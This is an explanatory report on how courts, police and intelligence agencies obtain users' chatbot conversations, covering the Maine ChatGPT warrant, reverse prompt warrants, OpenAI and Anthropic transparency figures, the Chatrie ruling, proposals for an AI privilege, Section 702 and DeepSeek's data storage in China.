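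The order applied to users of ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions, and to most businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not apply to the Enterprise and Edu versions, or to businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, which ordinary ChatGPT users cannot get. Under such an agreement, OpenAI stores neither prompts nor answers, so it had nothing to preserve.

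OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, and the company went back to erasing chats within 30 days of deletion. It kept the deleted chats it had saved from April to September in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. It is unclear whether OpenAI has erased them since, and a warrant can require the company to hand over any that remain.

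The publishers also demanded 20 million conversations, which OpenAI opposed in *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025). The court ordered OpenAI to hand over that many, picked at random from the two years to November 2024, after removing identifying details. These chats were for the publishers' side of the lawsuit, not for any government. A separate order in May 2025 only required OpenAI to keep chats, but TechRadar's *You thought your ChatGPT conversations were private. The courts disagree* wrongly says it made OpenAI hand over 20 million deleted ones.

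### What the companies keep

OpenAI stores the chats in a personal account until the user deletes them, according to Eleftheria Online's *Οι «εξομολογήσεις» μας στα chatbots δεν είναι τόσο ιδιωτικές όσο νομίζουμε*, a Greek account of a Washington Post investigation. Someone who never deletes chats may therefore have years of them on file. OpenAI and Anthropic both normally erase deleted chats within 30 days. Both also offer a private mode, called temporary chat at OpenAI and incognito chat at Anthropic. OpenAI may keep even deleted and temporary chats if it has banned the user for breaking its rules, and such users are more likely than most to interest the police.

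Since late 2025, Anthropic has kept consumers' data for up to five years if they let it train models on their chats. In 2025, Google deleted Gemini chats after 18 months by default, but it kept chats for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, if human reviewers had read them.

Detaching chats from accounts makes them harder for investigators to use. In a discussion summarized in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026), Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, explained that a government can link data to a particular user only if the company has stored it in a way that allows this. He also worried about AI agents. An agent that works inside someone's email and web browser may have access to private messages, screenshots and passwords, so its maker could have much more to hand over than a list of prompts.

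### The warrant in Maine

In October 2025, Brewster (2025) reported in Forbes on the first known warrant for ChatGPT prompts. Agents of Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), part of the Department of Homeland Security, had obtained it in Maine. Pfefferkorn, in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, explains how the warrant worked.

Homeland Security Investigations was trying to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites where people shared child sexual abuse material. Visitors reach such sites through software that hides their location, so agents could not simply trace him. While talking online with an undercover agent, he mentioned that he used ChatGPT. He also shared some of his prompts and the responses. The prompts were unrelated to the sites. In one, he asked what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q, a character from *Star Trek*.

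HSI did not know whose account it was, but OpenAI could search for the conversations. The agent described two exchanges in a sworn statement, and a judge issued a warrant for the matching account. HSI wanted the user's name, address and payment data, and details of his other conversations. OpenAI sent back a spreadsheet, whose contents are not public. The government has since arrested a suspect. HSI may have identified him without the spreadsheet, because he had told the agent a good deal about his life.

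HSI used the warrant to find an unknown suspect from evidence it already had, whereas police usually start with a suspect and look for evidence about him. Civil liberties lawyers worry about this kind of search, but HSI's warrant was narrow. The affidavit gave strong grounds to suspect whoever had written those prompts. The warrant was also very unlikely to lead to the wrong account, because the account had to match two long replies as well as a prompt. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so two people who type the same question seldom get the same long answer.

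### How a reverse prompt warrant could reach thousands

With a reverse prompt warrant, police start from a prompt and ask the company who typed it. The warrant becomes much broader when many people might have asked the same thing. Google already receives equivalent warrants for its search engine. The Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment* describes these keyword warrants, which give police the account information of users who searched for a particular term, such as the address where a crime occurred. An arsonist may well have looked up the address of the house he burned down, but Pfefferkorn points out that party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza may have looked it up too.

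Suppose somebody steals opioids from a hospital in Ohio, and the police ask OpenAI for every user who discussed withdrawal and hospital night shifts with ChatGPT that month. If one in 100,000 of a billion users had done so, the list would have 10,000 names. It would include Ruth Kessler, and perhaps pharmacists, student nurses and a crime novelist. The thief might not be on it, since the police would only be guessing that he had used ChatGPT. They would have no specific reason to suspect any one of the 10,000, which is the main constitutional objection to such warrants.

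The size of the list would also depend on how OpenAI searched. A search for exact words would miss anyone who had phrased the question differently. A language model could look for chats with a similar meaning, which would find more of the people the police wanted, but also many more unrelated users. The Maine case suggests that OpenAI can find an account from a piece of text, but it doesn't show how far back OpenAI can search or whether it can search by meaning.

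OpenAI's policy offers some protection by requiring that a demand contain enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". The company evidently thought two distinctive exchanges were enough. A question that 10,000 people had asked would not meet the requirement. But OpenAI can change its policy, and a judge who disagreed with its reading could order it to comply with a demand.

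The *Chatrie* case shows how much users' privacy can depend on the company holding their data. According to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, Google first gave the police anonymized data on 19 phones near the robbed credit union. The police then asked for unlimited location data and account information for all 19, and narrowed the request to more data on nine only because Google insisted. Google eventually named three users. An AI company could release chats in similar stages, but anonymizing them would protect users less, because people mention their jobs, families and home towns in chats.

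Companies can also contest demands that look political. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would fight a warrant based on prompts about protests, abortion or immigration status. In the first half of 2026, Reddit challenged four federal grand jury subpoenas for data on people who had posted about Immigration and Customs Enforcement, according to Cybernews' *Reddit defied US and German attempts to unmask users*. The government either withdrew its demands or did not pursue them.

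A more reliable defence is to make the search impossible, as Google did by storing location histories on users' phones. A chatbot company cannot copy this completely, because its servers usually have to process the prompt. It could encrypt old chats so that only the user could open them, but that would make it harder to investigate abuse or use the chats to improve its models.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic report

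OpenAI received 37 requests for user data from governments in the first half of 2024. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* puts the figure for the first half of 2026 at 794, more than 21 times as many. The percentages in this table are the share of requests in response to which OpenAI disclosed data:

| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 (62%) | 8 (75%) | 0 | 37 |
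| July–December 2024 | 57 (75%) | 13 (77%) | 1 (100%) | 71 |
| January–June 2025 | – | – | – | – |
| July–December 2025 | 224 (65%) | 75 (83%) | 10 (10%) | 309 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 | 794 |

The figures for the first half of 2025 are missing, so the table doesn't show exactly when the number jumped from 71 to 309. OpenAI's summary for 2026 does not include disclosure rates.

Requests for content, such as chats, have made up between 18% and 24% of the total in every period shown. The rest mostly sought names, email addresses and payment details. OpenAI has disclosed data more often for content requests than for non-content ones, perhaps because a judge has usually checked a warrant before the company receives it. It disclosed data much less often for emergency requests, for which police need no warrant. In late 2025, it did so for only one of the ten it received.

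OpenAI disclosed content from 84 accounts in the second half of 2025, or roughly one for every 9.5 million of ChatGPT's about 800 million weekly users at the time. That is a small share, but one account can contain thousands of exchanges.

Requests are also growing much faster than the number of users. OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, according to Business Novinite's *OpenAI има над 1 млрд. активни потребители за по-малко от 4 години*. It therefore received about one request per 2.6 million users in late 2025 and one per 1.1 million in early 2026. Pfefferkorn had predicted this kind of rise, writing that once investigators learn a company has useful data and answers valid demands, others follow.

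Reddit received 1,306 standard requests for account information in the first half of 2026, although it has fewer users than ChatGPT. This may be because threats on Reddit are often public, so the police need only the poster's name, whereas they usually don't know what someone has typed into ChatGPT. Reddit disclosed data in 69% of cases, close to OpenAI's overall rate of 68% in late 2025. Reddit also rejected 34 requests from people posing as government agencies. An AI company that failed to spot a fake request could give a user's private chats to a stalker or a foreign spy.

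Anthropic reported far fewer requests. It received none in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two content requests, covering eight accounts, and provided data for both. It also received 20 non-content requests, covering 55 accounts, and provided data for seven, a rate of 35% compared with OpenAI's 65%. Anthropic may be harder to persuade, and it encourages agencies to ask its customers directly where possible. But with only 20 requests, a few unusual cases could account for much of the gap, and neither company's report explains why particular requests produced no data.

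Anthropic received another seven requests to preserve data from 29 accounts. These requests disclose nothing by themselves, but they can prevent data from being deleted after 30 days, even if the user has no idea that the police are interested. OpenAI promises to tell users before it discloses their data to a government, except in emergencies or when the law forbids it. It says only that it may tell them about preservation requests.

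### Other ways chats reach the police

These figures exclude secret national security demands, which OpenAI reports only as a range (0 to 249 for late 2025). They also exclude chats that police get from other sources and chats that OpenAI passes on without a request.

The Washington Post investigation found about a dozen cases in two years in which chatbot transcripts served as evidence in court. In many of them the chats came from the user's own phone or computer, where a company's warrant policy does not protect them. In a vandalism case described by the Congressional Research Service, police said the suspect gave them his passcode and agreed to a search. They found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields.

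OpenAI also contacts the police on its own initiative. It looks for imminent and credible threats to other people, partly with automated systems. It made over 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). At that rate, it would make more than 400 in half a year, well over twice the number of content requests it received in the first half of 2026.

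OpenAI has come under pressure to report more users to the police. It had banned the account of the suspect in a February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but had not alerted the police, and Sam Altman later apologized. Anthropic also reports users. In October 2026, according to TechRadar, prosecutors charged a Florida woman after Anthropic's system flagged her conversations with Claude for human review and the company contacted the police. She had reportedly been using Claude as a diary.

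Far more information about OpenAI's users probably reaches the authorities through child protection reports than through warrants and subpoenas. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material, and OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, about 160 times the number of government requests it received. OpenAI says the reports can include information about the user and that the centre forwards them to the police. One user can be the subject of several reports, so the number of people reported is lower.

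Private litigants can also demand chats. OpenAI has a separate process for civil subpoenas and promises to notify users where it legally can (OpenAI, 2026).

### Why prompts probably count as content

The Stored Communications Act's warrant rule covers chats only if prompts and replies count as content, which the Act defines as information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. A prompt easily fits that description, but it is unclear whether a person who types to a machine is communicating with anyone.

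Pfefferkorn points out that for more than 20 years, courts have readily treated a person's exchange with a website as an electronic communication, even though a computer is at the other end. They have also treated search queries and entries in online forms as content. She thinks the same reasoning covers a chatbot's replies, including text, images and video. Richard Salgado and Stephanie Pell, two surveillance law experts she cites, conclude from the Act's legislative history that a communication doesn't need a second person.

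Federal agents have acted as if this were right. The affidavit in Maine cited the part of the Act that deals with warrants for content, and the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. These examples are useful evidence, but they do not bind the government. Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent in Maine may have just copied the wording from a template for email warrants.

Reverse searches, in which police ask who typed a prompt, complicate the argument because the answer may be only a name, and a prosecutor could claim that a subpoena is enough to get it. But OpenAI would have to search the content of a vast number of conversations to find that name. NACDL, an association of defence lawyers that represented Chatrie, made a similar objection to geofence warrants, which required Google to search the location histories of hundreds of millions of people to identify a few. Paul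 Ohm, a law professor cited by Pfefferkorn, argues that the Act probably does not authorize reverse searches even with a warrant. HSI got a warrant that targeted one person, so its case did not test either argument.

### What *Chatrie* settled and left open

Congress could weaken the Act, so users would be safer if the Constitution also protected their chats. The Supreme Court moved toward such protection on 29 June 2026, when it ruled 6–3 for Chatrie.

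Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, rejected an "app-by-app, feature-by-feature" approach to privacy. She wrote that people do not give up their protection "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Asking a chatbot for advice is now one of those ordinary things. The Court also refused to exempt small amounts of data, so police could not avoid any constitutional protection for chats by asking for a single prompt.

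Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He would ask whether the police had searched a person's "papers" or "effects", the Fourth Amendment's terms, and he compared Chatrie's location history to an electronic diary. A chat log is much more like a diary than location history is, so he may be a sixth vote for protecting chats.

In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito warned that the majority's logic could extend to a person's Google searches and Amazon purchases. He also wrote that such records fall squarely within the third-party doctrine and that the ruling does not openly change this. A prosecutor who wanted chats without a warrant would quote that passage, because users send prompts to OpenAI as deliberately as they send searches to Google.

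The Court left it to a lower court to decide whether each step of the *Chatrie* warrant was specific enough and supported by probable cause. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have ruled the search unconstitutional because officers kept demanding more data without going back to a judge. If the lower courts agree with her, a reverse prompt warrant that let police and OpenAI narrow down a list between themselves would be open to challenge. If they approve Google's procedure, investigators will be able to copy it. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) notes that the decision may also affect warrants for search terms, which resemble prompts more closely than locations do.

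A defendant who wins this argument may still fail to get the evidence excluded. Under the good-faith exception, prosecutors can generally use evidence that police obtained while reasonably relying on a warrant, even if a court later finds the warrant defective. Alito predicted that the exception would defeat Chatrie's attempt to exclude the evidence, and according to NC Criminal Law, he is probably right. The first people whom police identify through an overbroad reverse prompt warrant could therefore go to prison even if they prove that the warrant was unlawful.

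### Proposals for an AI privilege

Even if the law always required a warrant for chats, police with a warrant could still obtain them, and prosecutors could still read them out in court. A legal privilege would go further, because it lets a person keep certain conversations, such as those with a lawyer or a psychotherapist, out of court even when they are relevant.

Altman suggested something like an "AI privilege" in June 2025, while OpenAI was fighting the order to keep deleted chats. The next month he said on a podcast that people use ChatGPT as a therapist and life coach without the confidentiality a professional would give them. He called this a "huge issue" (Levenson, 2026, *How ChatGPT conversations became 'a treasure trove' of evidence in criminal investigations*).

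The courts have not created such a privilege. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), the former head of a bankrupt financial company had discussed his legal situation with Claude while facing a fraud investigation. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use the chats because a chatbot is not a lawyer and its users cannot become its clients. Law firms soon began warning clients that prosecutors and opponents could demand their chats, according to a Reuters report excerpted in beSpacific's *Major law firms are warning clients* (2026).

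The best argument for a privilege covering ChatGPT conversations resembles the one the Supreme Court accepted for psychotherapists in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996). Patients will not speak frankly if they fear their words will come up in court, and then therapy cannot help them. Society loses more from that than it gains from the evidence, much of which would never have existed without the promise of confidentiality. People who can't afford a therapist, or who live far from one, may turn to ChatGPT instead, and it seems unfair that only those who can pay get confidentiality.

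But people already confide in chatbots without a legal privilege. In a survey by DuckDuckGo, which sells privacy products and so has an interest in the result, 75% of respondents did not know that police could subpoena their chats. People who don't know about this risk can hardly be holding back because of it. More may hold back as more chats turn up in trials, and some of the women whom Kaleva and colleagues interviewed were already doing so about abortion. For now, it is easier to argue that users have confided without understanding the risk than that the law is stopping them from seeking help.

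A legal privilege for conversations with chatbots could do considerable harm to justice. Florida prosecutors allege that a man charged with murdering two students asked ChatGPT, days before they disappeared, what would happen to a person put in a garbage bag and thrown in a dumpster. Attorney-client privilege has an exception for planning a crime but protects a confession made afterwards. Any plausible privilege for chatbot conversations would have the same exception, but it might also protect later confessions.

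Deciding which chats a privilege should cover would also be hard. A lawyer's client knows when a consultation has begun, but Kessler might ask the same chatbot about her brother's addiction, a spreadsheet and her tax return in one sitting. The analogy with doctors and lawyers could not justify protecting every chat. If the privilege covered only medical, legal or emotional advice, a judge would have to read the chats to sort them, and users would not know in advance which ones were protected.

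Professionals also earn their clients' confidence by accepting duties. A therapist who gossips about patients can lose her licence. AI companies have no such licence, and they may train on users' chats, let employees review them and report some to the police. Congress could impose a duty of confidentiality in exchange for the privilege, but the companies would then have to give up valuable uses of the data.

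A privilege might also protect OpenAI. When Altman argued for one, the company was resisting the publishers' demand for chats. By May 2026, families of the Canadian shooting victims were suing OpenAI, and Florida's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation into it. In both cases, critics blamed what ChatGPT had told a suspect. A privilege normally belongs to the client, so OpenAI should not be able to use one to hide its own conduct. But if each user had to waive the privilege, people suing the company could struggle to show that ChatGPT had given the same dangerous advice to thousands of others.

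Congress could protect more people, with fewer of these problems, by amending the Stored Communications Act to classify prompts and replies as content, and by banning searches that start from a prompt unless it points to one account. Police could still read a murder suspect's chats with a warrant, as they can read his email, but Ruth Kessler would not end up on a list of 10,000 people. Neither this nor a privilege would necessarily stop an intelligence agency, which may want chats for information rather than as evidence and often does not need an ordinary warrant to get them.

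## Section 702 and secret orders to American technology companies

An American intelligence agency may be able to get a foreigner's chats from an American company without a warrant. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets a secret court approve a whole surveillance programme once a year. This power does not depend on whether a former official sits on the company's board. The section lapsed on 12 June 2026, but agencies can keep collecting until March 2027 under an approval the court gave before the lapse.

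### From certification to search

Congress passed Section 702 in 2008 after officials complained that they needed a separate court order for each foreigner whose messages an American company handled. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) describes the procedure that replaced those orders.

The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification containing the rules for choosing targets, handling the data and searching it later. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court checks the rules against the statute and the Fourth Amendment, then approves them for up to a year or orders changes. It does not approve individual targets. Goitein (2026), a surveillance specialist at the Brennan Center, testified to the Senate that the certifications then in force covered foreign governments,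 terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and the drug trade.

The agencies choose the targets themselves. Each target must be a foreigner whom the agency reasonably believes to be abroad. The agency doesn't have to suspect the target of anything, but a significant purpose of the collection must be to obtain foreign intelligence, which can include any information related to American foreign affairs. The government estimated that it had 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). That was about a fifth more than in 2024.

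The government then sends a company a directive, a written order to help. The company can ask the court to cancel the directive, but if it loses and still refuses to comply, the court can hold it in contempt. The government supplies "selectors", such as email addresses, and the company hands over communications to or from them. The agencies also scan traffic on the internet's main cables, but that is less useful for collecting chatbot conversations, because the traffic between a user and the company is encrypted.

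Agencies generally keep what they collect for at least five years and can search it for an American's name. FBI staff usually need approval from a supervisor or a lawyer for such a search, but not from a judge.

Suppose Elena, a Greek citizen who once worked with Ruth Kessler in Ohio, now keeps the accounts of a shipping firm in Piraeus that the NSA suspects of carrying Iranian oil. Elena has done nothing wrong, but she probably has useful information, so the agency may target her. If OpenAI were under a directive, the government could send it Elena's email address and receive her chats, including one in which she pasted a long message from Kessler about her brother's addiction and asked how to reply.

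Kessler's message would be in a government database, although the NSA could not have targeted Kessler herself. The FBI receives unfiltered data only on targets relevant to its own full national security investigations. If Elena were such a target, an agent who had reason to expect a search for Kessler's name to return foreign intelligence could run it and read about her brother.

Collecting a foreign target's email can expose Americans who wrote to that person. Collecting the target's private ChatGPT conversations would expose Americans mainly because the target described them or pasted in their words.

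### What the PRISM documents showed

The best evidence of how this power works at large technology companies comes from the documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. On 6 June that year, The Washington Post and The Guardian published slides from an NSA presentation on a programme called PRISM. The slides named nine American services and gave the date collection from each began, from Microsoft in September 2007 to Apple in October 2012. Google, Facebook, Yahoo, YouTube, Skype, AOL and PalTalk came in between. The material available included emails, chats, photos and stored files.

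One slide described collection "directly from the servers" of these companies, and both newspapers at first reported that the NSA had direct access to the servers. The companies denied it, and the Post soon revised its story. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had access to classified material, described a narrower process in which the government sent selectors to a company and the company sent back the matching communications.

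If the NSA had been free to browse the servers, it could have opened any account, including an American's, without the company knowing. Under the process the board described, the company knows which accounts the government wants and can object. The result was much the same, however, for users the NSA had selected.

Objecting to such orders has not worked well. Yahoo refused to comply with a directive issued under the short-lived law that preceded Section 702, and lost in court in 2008. According to court papers released in 2014, the government had threatened to fine Yahoo $250,000 a day.

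The Post also reported in October 2013 that the NSA and its British counterpart had copied data travelling between Google's and Yahoo's overseas data centres. That collection bypassed the companies and did not depend on Section 702, so the law's lapse would not prevent it from happening again.

### Whether an AI company is a provider

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed in 2013, so the PRISM documents cannot show whether Section 702 applies to them. The government may send directives only to an "electronic communication service provider", and no published ruling decides whether a chatbot company is one. Google and xAI fit that term more clearly, because Google runs Gmail and xAI is part of SpaceX, which sells internet access through Starlink, though either company might argue that its chatbot is a separate service.

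The statute lists several kinds of provider. The last column of this table is a judgement about how well ChatGPT or Claude fits each:

| Kind of provider | What the statute covers | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications carrier | Companies that carry others' communications for a fee | Poor |
| Electronic communication service | Services that give users "the ability to send or receive" communications | Good if messages to a machine count |
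| Remote computing service | "Computer storage or processing services" offered to the public | Good |
| Other communication service provider | Those with access to communications in transit or in storage | Fairly good |
| Other service provider (added in 2024) | Those with access to "equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications | Very good |

A chatbot company processes the public's prompts on its own computers and stores the results, which is close to the plain meaning of remote computing. The Stored Communications Act uses the same definition, and most lawyers think that Act covers chatbots. ChatGPT also has group chats where users message each other, so at least for that feature, OpenAI looks like an ordinary messaging service.

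OpenAI could reply that Congress wrote the definition of remote computing in 1986 for businesses that sent their records to an outside computer, not for a machine that composes answers. It could add that a person talking to software is not communicating with anyone, although courts have rejected similar arguments about websites. It could also point out that the surveillance courts rejected the government's reading in 2023, when they ruled that the definition did not cover one company, reportedly a data centre for cloud computing.

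Congress responded to that ruling in April 2024 by adding the last category in the table. It exempted hotels, homes, restaurants and community facilities, but Goitein argues that the new wording still covers grocery stores, barber shops and office landlords, because they provide a service and have access to phones or computers. The Biden administration promised to use the change only for the kind of provider in the 2023 case, but that promise does not bind the Trump administration.

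Others consider the change modest. The Congressional Research Service summarizes their view that a directive is still useful only if the company can obtain the communications of foreigners abroad. That requirement might protect a local barbershop, but not OpenAI, most of whose users live outside the United States.

A court would therefore probably treat OpenAI and Anthropic as providers, even if Congress repealed the 2024 addition. If a court did not, the government could try to get users' chats from the cloud companies that store them, though encryption might limit what those companies could hand over.

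No public record shows that OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI has received a Section 702 directive, or that Google or Microsoft has received one for its chatbot. The lack of a record is weak evidence that no such directive exists, because a company that receives one must keep it secret.

### National security letters and gag orders

The FBI can also demand some records without a judge's approval by issuing a national security letter. A senior official certifies that the records are relevant to an investigation of international terrorism or foreign spying. With a letter to a communications company, the FBI can get a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records, but not the content of messages. It could find out who pays for a ChatGPT account, for example, but not read the chats.

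The law on these letters covers electronic communication services but, unlike Section 702, does not mention remote computing. An AI company that was only a remote computing service could reasonably argue that it does not have to comply.

National security letters usually come with a gag order. If the FBI certifies that disclosure could endanger national security, an investigation or someone's safety, the company may tell only its lawyers and the people whose help it needs to comply. Since 2015, a company has been able to make the government justify the gag in court, and the FBI must review whether it is still necessary when the investigation closes or after three years. A user may still not learn about a letter for years, if ever.

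Prosecutors can get gag orders with ordinary warrants and subpoenas too, but a judge has to find that telling the user would cause harm, such as the destruction of evidence. Those cases often end in a public trial, unlike many intelligence investigations. However, the government must notify defendants if it intends to use evidence from Section 702 surveillance against them.

### Why the published ranges settle so little

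A company under a gag order may publish figures on national security demands only in ranges set by Congress. If it counts national security letters separately from surveillance orders, it must use ranges of 500 or 1,000. If it combines them, it may use ranges of 250 for a six-month period or 100 for a year. OpenAI has reported 0 to 249 because its reports cover six months, and Anthropic has reported 0 to 99 because its reports cover a year.

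Every set of reporting ranges starts at zero. Suppose one AI company received a single directive last year and handed over the complete chats of 60 foreigners, while another received three letters asking for three customers' names. Both could report 0 to 99 demands affecting 0 to 99 accounts, and so could a company that had received no demands.

A company that publishes a range may never have received a demand. Without a demand, it has no gag order to obey and could say so, but a cautious company might use a range from the start so that a later change in wording would not reveal its first demand.

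The ranges do set an upper limit. If Anthropic's report for 2024 is accurate, national security demands targeted no more than 99 of its accounts that year, so the government was not using them to collect Claude users' chats on a large scale. The report does not cover later years, and Claude has many more users now.

The limit also applies only to demands the company itself received, not to data that the government bought from brokers, intercepted abroad or obtained from another company. Even the more detailed reports can be out of date, because a company must leave out its first surveillance order for a new product for 540 days. A directive covering a new chatbot could therefore be almost 18 months old before it affected those figures.

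### The lapse and the attempt to renew

Congress postponed Section 702's expiry from April 2026 to June. In late April the House voted 235–191 to renew it until 2029, in a bill that also banned the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital currency. On 5 June the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Six days later the House failed to pass a short extension, according to Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026).

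*Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) attributed a collapse in Democratic support partly to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a mortgage official loyal to him, to briefly lead the intelligence director's office.

The lapse has had little practical effect so far. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals and directives remain in force until they expire. The court gave its latest approval in March 2026, and collection can continue until 17 March 2027. In November the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the number of foreign communications collected had not fallen substantially. He still wanted a quick renewal because he feared companies might stop complying.

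A company that tried this would probably lose. The transition rules preserve both its duty to comply and its protection from lawsuits by users. In 2008, the surveillance court enforced a directive against Yahoo after the law authorizing it had expired. It is less clear whether the government could now serve a first directive on a company that did not have one in June. If no AI company had received one by then, the lapse may have given AI companies' users some temporary protection.

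Congress has been debating searches of Americans' data while the court's latest ruling on them, from March, is still secret. The legal deadline for declassifying the ruling was 13 September, according to *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA* (Macon, 2026). Senators Ron Wyden and Adam Schiff have said the ruling concerns how analysts can read Americans' messages without a warrant.

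Supporters of renewal wanted to pass it before Democrats took control of Congress in January 2027. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, warned that a renewal in 2027 would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). He and the administration expected the new Congress to demand stricter rules. One plan was to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

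By early December that bill was itself in doubt. *So much to do, so little time* (Jewish Insider, 2026) reported that some key lawmakers feared it would fail for the first time in decades because of disagreements over its cost and the Iran war. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill* (Richman, 2026) reported that the Senate majority leader took a first step on 3 December towards a package that might include the bill, but the text was not yet public. Congress had not renewed Section 702 by 5 December.

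If it does not do so by March, the government will generally need an individual order for each target. To target Elena, it would have to show probable cause that she was an agent of a foreign power, and her job keeping a shipping firm's accounts would not be enough. Two senior Republican senators have already urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

### The dispute over warrants

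The main dispute is about searches for Americans' data, not spying on foreigners. Civil liberties groups want agencies to get a warrant or other court order before they read an American's messages in the Section 702 databases. The administration wants the law restored without that requirement.

The Attorney General, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the CIA warned Congress in a joint November letter that delay would endanger lives at home and troops abroad. The government has said that more than 60% of the President's daily intelligence briefing relies on Section 702 information. Nakasone defended the power in similar terms when he ran the NSA. These claims support having the programme, but they do not show that agencies need to search its data for information about Americans without a warrant.

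Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, argued against requiring warrants for these searches. He told Congress that agents usually run them early in an investigation, before they have probable cause or can show a court that the matter is urgent. If the FBI learned that foreign hackers had discussed an American engineer, for example, it might want to find out quickly whether she was their victim or their accomplice, but it could not get a warrant without evidence that she had done something wrong. Officials say a warrant rule would make them ignore threats described in messages they had already collected lawfully.

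Goitein answers that lawful possession does not always give the government a right to search. Police who lawfully seize a phone during an arrest still need a warrant to look through it. She also lists many abuses. FBI agents ran 141 searches for the communications of people who had protested the police killing of George Floyd. They also searched for 19,000 donors to a political campaign and for people who had come to the FBI to carry out repairs. In March 2022 the government reported more than 278,000 searches that broke the rules.

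FBI searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, after the FBI introduced stricter approval rules that Congress later wrote into law. But the 2025 figure was about a third higher than the 2024 figure. The Justice Department's inspector general found that agents had used at least one search tool in 2024 without recording all their searches, so the official count for that year may be too low.

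Courts disagree about whether the Constitution requires a warrant for these searches. The surveillance court has allowed them without one. In a decision made public in 2025, a federal trial judge in New York ruled that the government generally needs a warrant, but let prosecutors use the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

The critics have the better case for some kind of court approval. At a few thousand searches a year, approval would be much less of a burden than in 2022, and a rule could make exceptions for emergencies and for victims who consent. As Wray points out, the requirement would hinder early investigations, but agents with too little evidence to convince a judge are also the most likely to be searching on a hunch. AI strengthens the critics' case. In a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public*, a coalition argues that AI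 tools make it cheap to analyze Americans' data at scale. That would make every message in the database easier to exploit.

A warrant rule would protect Kessler if an FBI agent searched for her name, but the NSA could still collect Elena's chats and search them without a warrant because she is a foreigner using an American company's chatbot. Americans who use a Chinese chatbot are also foreigners to the Chinese government, which regulates it.

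## DeepSeek and the Chinese state's access to chat data

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, released its R1 model in January 2025. Within days, its free chatbot overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US download chart. DeepSeek (2026) states in its current privacy policy that it collects, processes and stores users' personal data in China. It is much harder to establish whether Chinese government agencies read that data.

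### What DeepSeek collects and keeps

DeepSeek's policy covers what users type and upload, along with their account details, device and network data, logs, location and cookies. Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data* (2025) noted that ChatGPT and Claude collect a similar volume of data. DeepSeek's early policy also listed users' keystroke patterns, which alarmed many people. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that DeepSeek later told South Korea's regulator it had drafted that line before deciding what to collect, and had never gathered such data.

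DeepSeek keeps chats for as long as the user has an account. Users can delete their chat history, but the policy sets no deadline for erasing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic normally erase deleted chats within 30 days. In its notice to European users, DeepSeek (2025) listed prompts, device data and logs as data it may use to improve and train its technology, and the 2026 version adds account details and location.

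Under the policy, users should not enter sensitive data, such as details of their health or religion, but many will enter it anyway, as ChatGPT users do.

DeepSeek's privacy policy lets it share any of this data with public authorities if it believes in good faith that sharing is necessary for certain purposes. OpenAI's policy is about as permissive, so the wording matters less than which government can demand the data and what limits that government.

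### Italy's block

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 asking what data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores and was not subject to EU data protection law. The Garante found that Italians who had already registered could still use the service. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

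The order found that DeepSeek had not answered the main questions, had published its policy only in English and had no representative in the EU. It also held that storing the data in China breached EU rules on data security. It did not find that any Chinese agency had obtained an Italian user's chats.

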